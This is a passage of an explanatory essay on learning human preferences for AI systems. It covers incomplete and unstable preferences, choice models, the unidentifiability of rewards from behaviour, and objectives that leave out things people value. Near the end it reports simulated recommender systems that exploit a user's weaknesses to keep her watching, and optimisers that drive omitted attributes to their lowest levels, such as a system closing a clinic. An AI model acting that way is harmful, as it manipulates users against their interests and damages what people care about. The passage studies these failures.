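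Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person who can stay in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and emigrating scores 2 and 7. She prefers one life to another only if it is better in at least one respect and no worse in the other, so she prefers neither option. Adding the two scores gives 10 for staying and 9 for emigrating. Counting security three times gives 14 and 23. Both formulas are consistent with every preference she has, but staying scores higher under the first and emigrating scores higher under the second.

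Her lack of a preference is different from indifference, and philosophers show the difference by slightly improving one option. If she were indifferent between the two lives, an extra hundred dollars for staying would make her prefer to stay. Staying with the money is better than staying without it, which is exactly as good as leaving, so by transitivity staying with the money is better than leaving. If she still has no preference once the money is added, she was not indifferent between the two lives.

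The test does not rule out ignorance. Someone looking at two large jars of coins may be unable to tell which is worth more, and adding a penny to one jar won't help her, even though one of them is worth more. Philosophers dispute whether there is also a hidden fact about which life she prefers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, as evidence that people's preferences really are incomplete.

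A program that learns from forced choices can't detect such a gap directly. If the emigrant picks each life about half the time, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two lives nearly equal utilities. If the extra money added 0.05 to the utility of staying, she would choose to stay 51.2% of the time instead of 50%. A researcher would need roughly 12,500 answers to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

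Gaps in preferences could also become more common as descriptions grow. If a person cared about ten things that vary independently, and refused to trade any of them against another, she could rank only one in 512 randomly chosen pairs. People do make many trade-offs, so the share they can rank should be higher. An AI system could represent the gaps, for example by giving each option a range of utilities, and then ask for guidance or choose any option that no other beats. But it would not have the complete ranking that a single utility function provides.

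### When the question changes the answer

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences can reverse when researchers ask about them in a different way. In a typical pair of bets from this line of research, one offers an 8 in 9 chance of winning $4 and the other a 1 in 9 chance of winning $40. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The opposite reversal was rare, so random error is a poor explanation.

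Suppose someone chooses a safer bet over a long shot, but values the safer bet at $3 and the long shot at $6. A program that learned from her choices would rank the two bets in the opposite order from one that learned from her prices. A common explanation is that naming a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the odds. On this view, she constructs her answer in a way that depends on the form of the question, rather than reporting a stored ranking.

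Some economists, including Charles Plott, reply that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu reported in 1990 that reversals largely disappeared once experimenters traded with people at the inconsistent prices those people had set, so that they repeatedly lost money. This is good evidence about bets, which a person can play many times in an afternoon, but nobody can practice the same way with complete futures by living through one, exchanging it for another and learning from the loss.

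### Paying to save birds

Public policy often concerns things people never buy, such as wildlife they will never see. Contingent valuation is a method that surveys people on how much they would pay for such things. After the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, Exxon expected officials to use this method to estimate damages and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to examine it.

Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, surveyed 1,205 shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area. Each received a booklet about migrating waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil in the Central Flyway, a migration route that does not pass through Georgia. New regulations would require owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise the price of oil products. Shoppers stated the most their household would agree to pay each year. The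 researchers randomly assigned each shopper one of three versions of the booklet, which differed only in the number of birds the nets would save.

| Birds saved each year | Share of the 8.5 million birds in the flyway | Average payment | Median payment | Average payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
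| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average payment by a tenth. The answers varied widely, so chance could have hidden some effect. A rough calculation from their spread gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference in average payment, from $21 less to $37 more for the largest number of birds than for the smallest. Even at $37 more, people would be paying less than one and a half times as much to save a hundred times as many birds.

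These averages exclude 29% of the answers, mostly because people gave no number or rejected the premise of the question. Each shopper saw only one version, so none contradicted herself. Someone who saw all three might well have offered more for more birds, but the comparison would have given her a scale she lacked when considering one number alone.

The team's preliminary interviews suggest another explanation. Many participants estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and the cost of covering a pond does not depend on how many birds land in it. Some worried that children might fall into the ponds. The researchers changed the wording to discourage both reactions, but shoppers may still have answered a somewhat different question from the one in the booklet. If so, their payments were reasonable responses to a larger situation they had partly imagined,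 and a learner would be wrong to treat them as the value of the birds.

Economists have argued ever since about "scope", meaning whether people offer to pay more when they would get more. In a 1997 review, *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Richard Carson argued that insensitivity to scope was not typical of such surveys. Only four of 22 studies that tested for it failed the test. In *Contingent Valuation* (2001), Carson, Flores and Meade concluded that careful design could resolve many of the method's alleged problems.

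Burrows reported a less favourable result in *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods*, which reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods that people value at least partly for reasons other than using them. Of these studies, 54% failed the test. The failure rate was 49% for studies from 1987 to 2001 and 59% for those from 2001 to 2016. These studies are especially relevant because much of a world-state would consist of things that any one person values without using.

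Passing the scope test shows that people offered more money for more of the good, but not that the difference was large enough. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, found only three studies that allowed a judgement about the size of the difference, and judged it too small in one of them. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the critics had misread their study.

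Many surveys do find some response to scope, so the economist Jerry Hausman went too far in 2012 when, according to the OECD, he claimed that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". But an AI system that had to weigh birds against hospitals would need to know how much more people value 200,000 birds than 2,000, and this literature rarely gives a trustworthy figure.

### Asking the same person again

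Describing the options more fully can make people's answers less consistent. Economists measure consistency by multiplying the utility difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a factor β. The smaller β is, the closer each choice is to a coin toss. J. R. DeShazo and German Fermo reported in 2002 that people chose less consistently when the options had more attributes. Sebastián Caussade and colleagues found in 2005 that the number of attributes added more noise than any other survey feature they varied.

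A learner needs more answers when the answers are noisier. The viewer who chose the better of two films 73% of the time had a β of 1, and a learner would need about ten independent answers from her for the majority to have a 95% chance of being right. If her β were 0.1 and the utility gap were the same, she would choose the better film 52.5% of the time, and the learner would need about 1,100 answers.

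Studies of moral choices help show which kinds of detail cause trouble. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. They repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing the order of the details. The larger of their two studies analysed 52 people, and its patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work and obesity.

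People gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on three pairs where almost everyone agreed, but between 86% and 88% of the time on three controversial pairs. Only five of the 52 people answered every repeated pair consistently. Careless clicking doesn't explain much of this inconsistency. A window asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

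The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain it either. The patients in all three controversial pairs differed in all five attributes, but so did the patients in one of the easy pairs. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much priority each person gave to each patient. Answers to the controversial pairs changed more often when the estimates for the two patients were similar.

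A random utility model predicts this pattern, because small errors are enough to reverse a close choice. People can therefore answer hard cases inconsistently even if their underlying utility function is stable. To look for changes in the function, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time. When the researchers fitted models to answers from simulated people who followed a fixed rule without error, the models agreed 89% of the time. So more than half of the disagreement would arise from having only 60 answers per session, even without errors or changes of mind. The rest could come from either.

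In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed the choices of 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions, in which the patients differed in up to eight attributes. On average, people changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when two attributes favoured each patient and the other four were equal. Conflict between the attributes evidently mattered more than how many of them differed, and two whole worlds would usually conflict in many respects.

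Models of the same person also agreed less when the sessions were further apart. A fixed utility function with fresh random errors each time would not produce that trend. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but the study lasted at most two weeks. In three of four tests on the 153 people with the least stable answers and models, a program trained on one session predicted later answers less accurately as time passed.

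Even a clear trend would not show which answers a learner should use. Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer attributes as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, which would make their later answers a better guide, or they may have been getting tired, which would make the earlier ones better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not contain enough information to distinguish these explanations, even when researchers follow the same people over time.

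### What would she prefer on reflection?

If people's answers are unstable, the right target for preference learning may be what they would prefer after careful thought. Yudkowsky's proposal to act on what people would want if they knew more is a version of this idea. A learner with this target can treat some answers as mistakes, but it still needs evidence of what people would prefer after careful thought.

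In the kidney studies, slower answers tended to be less stable, although Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to decisions that follow longer deliberation. On one controversial pair, answers that matched a person's usual choice took 9.1 seconds on average, compared with 13.7 seconds for answers that departed from it. People probably slow down when a choice is hard for them, so a slow answer may be a sign of uncertainty rather than a settled view.

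A better experiment would give people several weeks to consider the relevant facts and the strongest arguments on each side, and would randomly assign the order in which they heard the arguments. If the groups ended with different views, the result of reflection would depend on an arbitrary feature of the procedure, and there would be no single reflective preference to learn. Similar final views would be encouraging but not conclusive. Nobody can go through the process twice with a fresh mind, so researchers can't check whether each person would have reached the same view after hearing the arguments in a different order.

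They could also show a person her conflicting answers and ask which one she stands by. This would help when a slip or a misunderstanding caused the conflict. But her choice is another answer, and she might choose differently next month. Someone also has to decide which facts she hears, who explains them and when she has thought long enough.

People could reflect in these ways on kidney patients, and perhaps on the town's bridge. Reflecting fully on a pair of world-states would require exhaustive deliberation, which Savage thought impossible even for a picnic. A system would have to extrapolate from people's partial reflection on small worlds, and no observation of a person could confirm that it had done so correctly.

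### The reasons behind a preference

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that a bare ordering of options leaves out most of what a value learner needs, because it treats preferences as units with no internal structure. In one of his examples, a young child is shown a tray with five treats and another with two, and knows that she will get the treats on the tray she does not point at. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats anyway. A value learner that interpreted this choice literally would conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

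A learner with a good model of impulsive mistakes could avoid this error. Sotala's other objections are harder to answer this way. Wanting something and liking it depend on different processes in the brain, and a record of choices doesn't distinguish them. A drug user may want the drug and also want not to want it. A preference ordering alone also doesn't explain how values change or how to extend them to new circumstances, as when the invention of aeroplanes raised new questions about landowners' rights.

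As an alternative, Sotala tentatively defines values as mental concepts that have acquired positive or negative feeling through past rewards. The feeling depends on the person's condition as well as on the thing. He cites an experiment in which rats that normally disliked very salty water came to want and like it when their bodies lacked salt. If human values work similarly, a person could judge the same world better or worse depending on her condition when she considers it.

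Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that people construct preferences from something more basic. In their three-stage model, a person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as freedom or security. She then weighs these evaluations against one another, as far as she can in that situation. Finally, she decides, even if some options remain unranked. Her ranking comes from the second stage, so it need not exist before she faces the choice.

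Under this model, one approach is to learn a person's values themselves, which might apply to worlds she has never considered. These values are often more complex than the attributes in a survey. To judge whether an action was helpful, for example, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action contributed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject storing a list of comparisons between possible histories of the universe, because the list would take an enormous amount of space and give little guidance in a new situation.

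Decisions alone may reveal too little about what people value in a state of the world. If a resident votes to keep a clinic open, she may care about the health of its patients, the nurses' jobs or having a doctor within walking distance. Her vote is the same in each case, but a world with a distant hospital and excellent ambulances would satisfy her if she cares about the patients' health and not if she wants a doctor nearby.

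## Can noisy and irrational choices be turned back into preferences?

Suppose the town votes ten times over several years on whether to keep its clinic, and the resident votes to keep it seven times. If she has had a settled preference all along, at least three of her votes went against it. To work out what she prefers, and how strongly, a learner needs a choice model, which includes an account of how she makes mistakes.

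### Treating mistakes as noise

The most common account is that mistakes are random. In *Learning a decision maker's utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004), Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen treated inconsistent decisions as random deviations from a true utility function, which their algorithms tried to estimate. Earlier methods looked for a utility function that explained every decision a person made. If she was inconsistent, the only function that fitted might be a trivial one, such as one that values all options equally.

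AI researchers usually express this idea with the Boltzmann-rational model. It gives the probability that a person will choose action a as

P(a) = exp(β · U(a)) / Σ exp(β · U(b)), where the sum runs over every action b open to her

U(a) is her expected utility from action a, and β measures her consistency, as in the Bradley–Terry model, which is the special case with two actions. If three restaurants have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, a person with a β of 1 chooses them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With a β of 3, she chooses the best one 95% of the time.

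Choices alone can't determine β. If the resident votes to keep the clinic 70% of the time, the log odds are about 0.85, which equals β times the utility gap. The gap could be 0.85 with a β of 1, or 8.5 with a β of 0.1. More votes would make the percentage more accurate, but they wouldn't separate β from the utility gap.

This does no harm if β is the same for all her choices, because β then only sets the unit of measurement. But suppose she also chooses a stone bridge over a steel one 70% of the time. A learner that assumes a single β will conclude that the two issues matter equally to her. If she can easily picture the bridges (β = 1) but struggles to follow what closing the clinic would do (β = 0.1), the clinic actually matters ten times as much to her as the choice of bridge.

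*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log odds of a choice as a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats, plus the difference in utility between the options multiplied by the attention the person brings to that comparison. Two chatbot answers may split people evenly because they are equally good, or because one contains a serious error that few people notice. The standard Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in utility.

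Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. In an example adapted from Xing, options A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare each pair 100 times. Only the difference between B and C is easy to see.

| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | A wins 60 to 40 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | A wins 60 to 40 |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | B wins 88 to 12 |

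The majority is right about every pair. But when people compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total number of wins. A has 120 wins and B has 128, so the model puts B first. More data of the same kind would only make the learner more confident in this mistake.

Some evidence suggests that real votes depart from the standard model. If a single score per option explains people's choices, the log odds of choosing A over B and B over C should add up to the log odds of choosing A over C. Xing tested this on 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log odds unexplained, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where only scores and chance determined the votes. Chance alone would leave this much unexplained less than 1% of the time. But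 the scores still fitted the votes almost as well as any model could, and the discrepancy may have arisen because different people asked different questions.

### Mistakes that point the same way

Random errors tend to cancel out over many choices, but biases don't. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same choice each time, so a learner that models only random errors will infer that she wants to smoke.

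In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) tried to infer people's preferences and biases together. The bias they studied is hyperbolic discounting, in which a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures her impatience. If k is 1 and d is in days, $100 now is worth 100 to her and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so she takes the $100. If both payments are a month further off, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110. But when the month is up, she takes the $100 instead.

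Their simulated people walk around a small grid of streets looking for somewhere to eat. Alice sets off toward a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut all along, she could have gone to another doughnut shop closer to where she started, so perhaps she gave in to temptation. She might also prefer the farther shop, or not know that the nearer one was open. Beth, who foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the shop.

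The program takes many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience and random error, and calculates how probable each is given the route. In one test, a person ate at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, after a detour like Beth's. A program that allowed only for random errors inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The program that also allowed for impatience gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café.

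Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café. This is close to the program's answer, but the margin of error includes an even split, so it is weak evidence that people inferred a preference for the café despite the doughnuts. Their other experiments are more convincing. When 120 people rated explanations of routes like Alice's and Beth's, the highest-rated explanations were giving in to temptation and avoiding it. When people who knew less about the situation wrote their own explanations, the three most common kinds were the three the program rated highest.

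The program could find these explanations because its designers had included impatience and false beliefs among the possibilities. They also relied on human judges to decide whether its conclusions were reasonable, assuming that people are good at reading one another in simple, familiar situations.

### Three explanations for the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a program can't discover people's biases from behaviour alone. If it could, its designers wouldn't need to list them. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour.

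They assume the learner already knows the person's complete policy, meaning what she would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to observe. They model the person as a reward function R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all her skills, biases and mistakes. The learner must infer R and p from the policy.

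Suppose Alice always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit:

- She is rational, and R gives tea 1 and coffee 0.
- She is anti-rational and always chooses what she wants least, and R gives tea −1 and coffee 0.
- She has no preferences, so R is 0 for both, and her planner produces "tea" whatever R is.

The same trick works for a whole policy. The rational version gives a reward of 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for everything else. Every reward function fits her behaviour, because for each one there is some planner that turns it into her policy. Asking her doesn't help, because her answers are part of her policy, so the anti-rational Alice would also tell the learner that she loves tea.

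Many theories fit the evidence in other fields too, and scientists usually favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore tested whether choosing the simplest explanation would identify the right one. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward function.

The proof has two steps. First, running a planner on a reward function produces the policy, and this takes very little extra code, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy. Second, each of the three explanations needs only the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does". All three are therefore about as short as an explanation can be.

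The correct explanation is probably longer than the others, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it, since nobody has a formal definition of a correct explanation. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, so if the correct explanation were 20 bits longer, the rule would make it about a million times less probable.

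Another of their results does not depend on this argument. Reversing the sign of every reward in the correct explanation, and adding an instruction for the planner to reverse the signs back, leaves the policy unchanged and barely lengthens the program. So simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The proofs assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. Someone could invent a language that made the correct explanation shortest, but they would need to know that explanation first.

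The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that finding even a reasonable approximation of what a person wants would still be hard if we had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any series of observations. A system meant to get people what they want more reliably than they can themselves has to distinguish their goals from their mistakes, and predicting their behaviour perfectly doesn't do this.

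A learner can avoid these results by making assumptions about people that it hasn't learned from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a small set of them will be sufficient when combined with enough data. People evidently share many of them, since they often agree about what someone else wants. For instance, assuming that people usually get what they want in easy decisions rules out the anti-rational Alice.

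A choice is hard to interpret when both explanations are reasonable. If the resident votes to close the clinic in exchange for a tax cut next month, she may be undervaluing her future health, or she may badly need the money. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) list several kinds of normative assumption. Some are almost too obvious to state, such as the assumption that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. Others concern how to extend preferences to new and unexpected situations, which would make up most of a ranking of world-states. They think writing a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

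### Small errors in the choice model

An approximate choice model would be good enough if small errors in it caused only small errors in the inferred preferences. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan constructed small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so better models would reliably give better results. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model can cause very large errors in the reward.

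Suppose the resident presses the wrong button in one answer out of 100, whatever is at stake, and the learner's choice model does not allow for this. The model's predictions are then wrong by at most one percentage point. Asked to choose between a world with a deadly epidemic and the same world without it, she picks the epidemic 1% of the time by accident, and the learner infers a utility gap of ln(99/1), or about 4.6. She chooses to keep the clinic 70% of the time, from which the learner infers a gap of 0.85. It therefore treats the epidemic as between five and six times as bad as losing the clinic. A system that used these utilities would accept up to an 18% chance of the epidemic to save the clinic.

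Adding misclicks to the choice model would remove this error, but the learner would then know only that the gap was large, not whether the epidemic was ten times as bad or ten thousand times. When a person almost always makes the same choice, her rare exceptions are the only evidence about the size of the gap, and those are the answers most likely to be accidents. This would be a serious problem for world-states, but rarely for films, where few gaps are very large.

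### Choice models that work better

Researchers have found situations in which reasonable assumptions about people are enough to recover their preferences.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. If the tests were conclusive, every competent doctor would make the same decision, so we would learn nothing about how they weigh different mistakes. Uncertain cases are more informative. Let q be the probability that the patient is having a heart attack, c the loss from treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. Treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so treating is better whenever q is greater than c.

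A doctor who treats patients when the probability of a heart attack is above 10% therefore has a c of 0.1, and considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If the patients' probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 185 decisions would give a 95% chance of locating c to within 0.02, according to the formula that Laidlaw and Russell prove.

The method also works for some doctors who make systematic mistakes. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them, researchers can still infer c from his decisions. Under further conditions, they don't need to know which information he ignores.

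This is consistent with the theorem about planners and rewards, because Laidlaw and Russell make the kind of assumption it requires. They assume that the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which rules out the anti-rational doctor, and that he minimises expected loss within the limits of the rules he considers. They also assume that the learner knows how symptoms relate to heart attacks. A hospital could estimate this relationship from its records, but nobody has records of how often a new constitution leads to civil war in worlds like those an AI system might create.

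Another improvement concerns what people judge when they compare two pieces of behaviour. Many learners assume that people add up the rewards within each piece. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how far each one falls short of the best that was possible. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

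regret = value of the starting point − (rewards along the way + value of the end point)

where the value of a point is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from there.

Suppose a delivery van pays $1 for each move and earns $50 on arrival. Two vans start ten moves from their destination. After three moves, one is seven moves away and the other is thirteen. Both have spent $3, so a model that adds up rewards predicts that people will be indifferent between them. The first van has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 6, because it is six moves further away than it would have been on the shortest route. The regret model predicts that people will almost always prefer the first.

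Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data of the right kind, the regret model identifies a reward function with the same best behaviour as the true one. The model that adds up rewards doesn't guarantee this. For example, if the van earned $1 per move instead of paying $1, comparisons between routes of equal length could stay the same, but the best plan would be never to arrive.

The two models were tested on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who had first learned what each event in the task was worth in dollars. The regret model described people slightly better. On average, it gave about a 57% probability to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for the model that adds up rewards and 50% for guessing. With enough data, both models led to nearly optimal driving. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise the best course of action, which is hard when they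 are comparing government policies.

People may also still be finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries various kinds of film before deciding she enjoys thrillers most. The paper proves that what an observer can learn from her depends on how she learns.

In one model, a person's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero. An observer can then learn which option is best, but not how the others compare. For example, if she watches only thrillers from the start, she may dislike all other films or like all films equally.

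In the other model, she keeps choosing worse options some of the time, and her choice frequencies gradually approach those given by the Boltzmann-rational formula. An observer can then recover all the utilities, up to an arbitrary zero point, from how often she chooses each option. If she settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, then with a β of 1, the utility of thrillers is ln 2 (0.69) higher than that of comedies, which is ln 3 (1.10) higher than that of documentaries. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely chooses some of the options, and it requires the observer to know β. It also depends on her learning from repeated experience of the rewards, and nobody can repeatedly experience complete futures.

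### Checking a choice model against known stakes

In the experiments with real people, researchers had information besides people's choices. Knox and colleagues had told people what each event was worth, so they could see which choice model fitted better when the rewards were known, and could discard the answers of anyone who preferred crashing the van into a sheep. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Because the experimenters had set the angles, Xing could measure how sensitive each person was to a given difference. The most sensitive person had a β six times that of the least sensitive.

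Nobody knows the true utilities of world-states, so no one can check a choice model by comparing the utilities it infers with the true ones. A learner can still test its model on new choices and reject it if it predicts them badly. But good predictions don't confirm that the model has separated preferences from mistakes, since models of Alice as rational, anti-rational or indifferent all predict her behaviour perfectly.

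The researchers' instructions set the stakes in the van experiment, so it tested how people judge progress towards an assigned goal rather than their own goals. But small domains also offer evidence about what people themselves prefer. A viewer can watch both films and say which she enjoyed more, and if she often regrets a certain kind of choice, a learner has some reason to call it a mistake. She can't compare two complete worlds this way, because she can't live through both.

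Researchers could partly check choices between world-states for error by showing people two worlds that are identical except that a child recovers from an illness in one of them. Nearly everyone should choose the recovery, so researchers could use the share who don't to estimate how often people answer carelessly. However, that share would be a poor guide to errors in hard comparisons, where people in the kidney studies were much less consistent.

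Response times might help distinguish a close comparison from one in which people overlook something important. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the two bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference, but the response time contained some. However, someone who never notices a hidden flaw in a world may choose that world quickly, and her response time would wrongly suggest that she strongly prefers it.

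### Carrying biases over from small domains

Another approach is to measure people's biases in situations where the stakes are known, then correct for those biases in situations where the stakes are unknown. This would work only if the biases were similar in both kinds of situations.

The bars experiment found a sixfold range of sensitivity among people doing the same task. If the resident's β could lie anywhere in that range, her 70% preference for the clinic could reflect a utility gap anywhere from 0.31 to 1.88. Changing the task adds more uncertainty. In research on anchoring that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correction measured on wine would therefore be too small for chocolate, and we have little reason to expect it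 to be right for a choice between two systems of government.

The direction of a bias may carry over to new domains better than its size. Someone who is impatient about lunch may well be impatient about her pension. But a learner would still have to decide whether her impatience is a mistake in the new domain. She might regret eating a doughnut and call it a mistake herself, but she may not regret caring less about people who will live in 200 years than about people alive today, and philosophers disagree about whether that is wrong. Measuring how much she discounts the future therefore doesn't settle whether a system acting for her should do the same.

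Researchers could test how well corrections for bias carry over to larger tasks. Using tasks with known stakes, they could estimate people's biases in a small task, use the estimates to correct choices in a larger one, and then try a still larger one. If the corrections remained accurate as the tasks grew, it would be more reasonable to rely on them a little beyond the largest task, but a complete state of the world would be far larger than anything researchers could test.

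Accurate knowledge of people's biases also creates a risk that a system will exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated systems that choose one video a day from 1,000, with the goal of getting a user to watch it to the end. Whether she finishes it depends equally on how well it matches her preferences and how well it exploits her weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliffhangers. Only the match with her preferences benefits her.

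A system given both her preferences and her weaknesses got her to finish 77% of the videos, but left her worse off than if she had done something else. Her average score was about −2.4, where 0 is the value of her other activities. When a system simply chose the video she would like best, she finished only 46% of them, but her average score was about +3. The exact numbers depend on the formulas Gorman and Armstrong chose. They conclude that it is safer for a system to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and then deduce their values from behaviour. The most direct method available is to ask people what they value, but a learner still needs a choice model to interpret their answers.

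## What goes wrong when the description leaves out something people care about?

Even a learner with a perfect choice model can go wrong if its description of the options is incomplete. If a health questionnaire omits sleep, researchers can add it and interview people again. The stakes are higher when a powerful system uses an incomplete description to decide how to change the world. In a 2014 comment reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". This could be very bad if people care about one of those variables.

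### A budget with one item missing

Suppose a town has $9 million to divide among roads, schools and a clinic. A resident's utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, in millions, so each extra dollar for an item adds less than the one before. The best division gives each item $3 million, for a utility of 3 × √3 ≈ 5.20.

A learner whose description lists only roads and schools would score this division at 2 × √3 = 3.46. It can raise the score to 4.24 by giving $4.5 million each to roads and schools and nothing to the clinic, but the resident's utility then falls from 5.20 to 4.24. The learner's utilities for roads and schools are exactly right, but it closes the clinic because spending that money on roads and schools raises its score.

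Optimising an incomplete objective can still make things better. If the town had been spending all $9 million on the clinic, the resident's utility would have been 3, so the learner's plan would be an improvement. If the town had been spending $2 million on roads, $2 million on schools and $5 million on the clinic, her utility would rise from 5.06 to 5.20 as the learner began moving money, then fall to 4.24 as it continued. Someone who checked only the early results would think the system was working well.

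*Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, questions whether Russell's observation holds when a system only has to bring some variables to ordinary values. For example, a learner asked for a score of at least 3.46 could leave the equal division alone, but it could also close the clinic and leave the money unspent, since the target doesn't include the clinic.

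### When the loss has no limit

The damage in the budget example is limited because spending can't fall below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens without such a lower limit. In the paper's model, a state of the world is a list of attributes. People want more of each, but a resource constraint forces trade-offs between them. A designer gives a robot a proxy, an objective that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot maximizes it.

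They prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy will be at its lowest possible level. If one of these attributes were any higher, the robot could give up a little more of it in exchange for something in the proxy, so it would not have settled yet.

Their main theorem shows when the loss can be arbitrarily large. It requires four conditions:

- Utility and the use of resources both change continuously and increase with every attribute.
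- For any given level of utility, the feasible states that are at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.
- The robot pushes the proxy to its highest possible value, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

Under these conditions, the robot can push utility below any given level, no matter which attributes the designer included. The second condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could fully optimise at least one incomplete proxy while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

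Diminishing returns are one way to meet the second condition. Suppose we measure three attributes as changes from today, and the changes can't add up to more than zero. An attribute that has changed by x contributes 1 − exp(−x) to utility, so each further gain adds less and each further loss subtracts more. Today's utility is 0. The table shows what happens when a learner omits the third attribute.

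| Lowest possible level of the third attribute | Level of each of the other two | Learner's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 1.26 | −5.1 |
| −5 | 2.5 | 1.84 | −146 |
| −10 | 5 | 1.99 | −22,023 |

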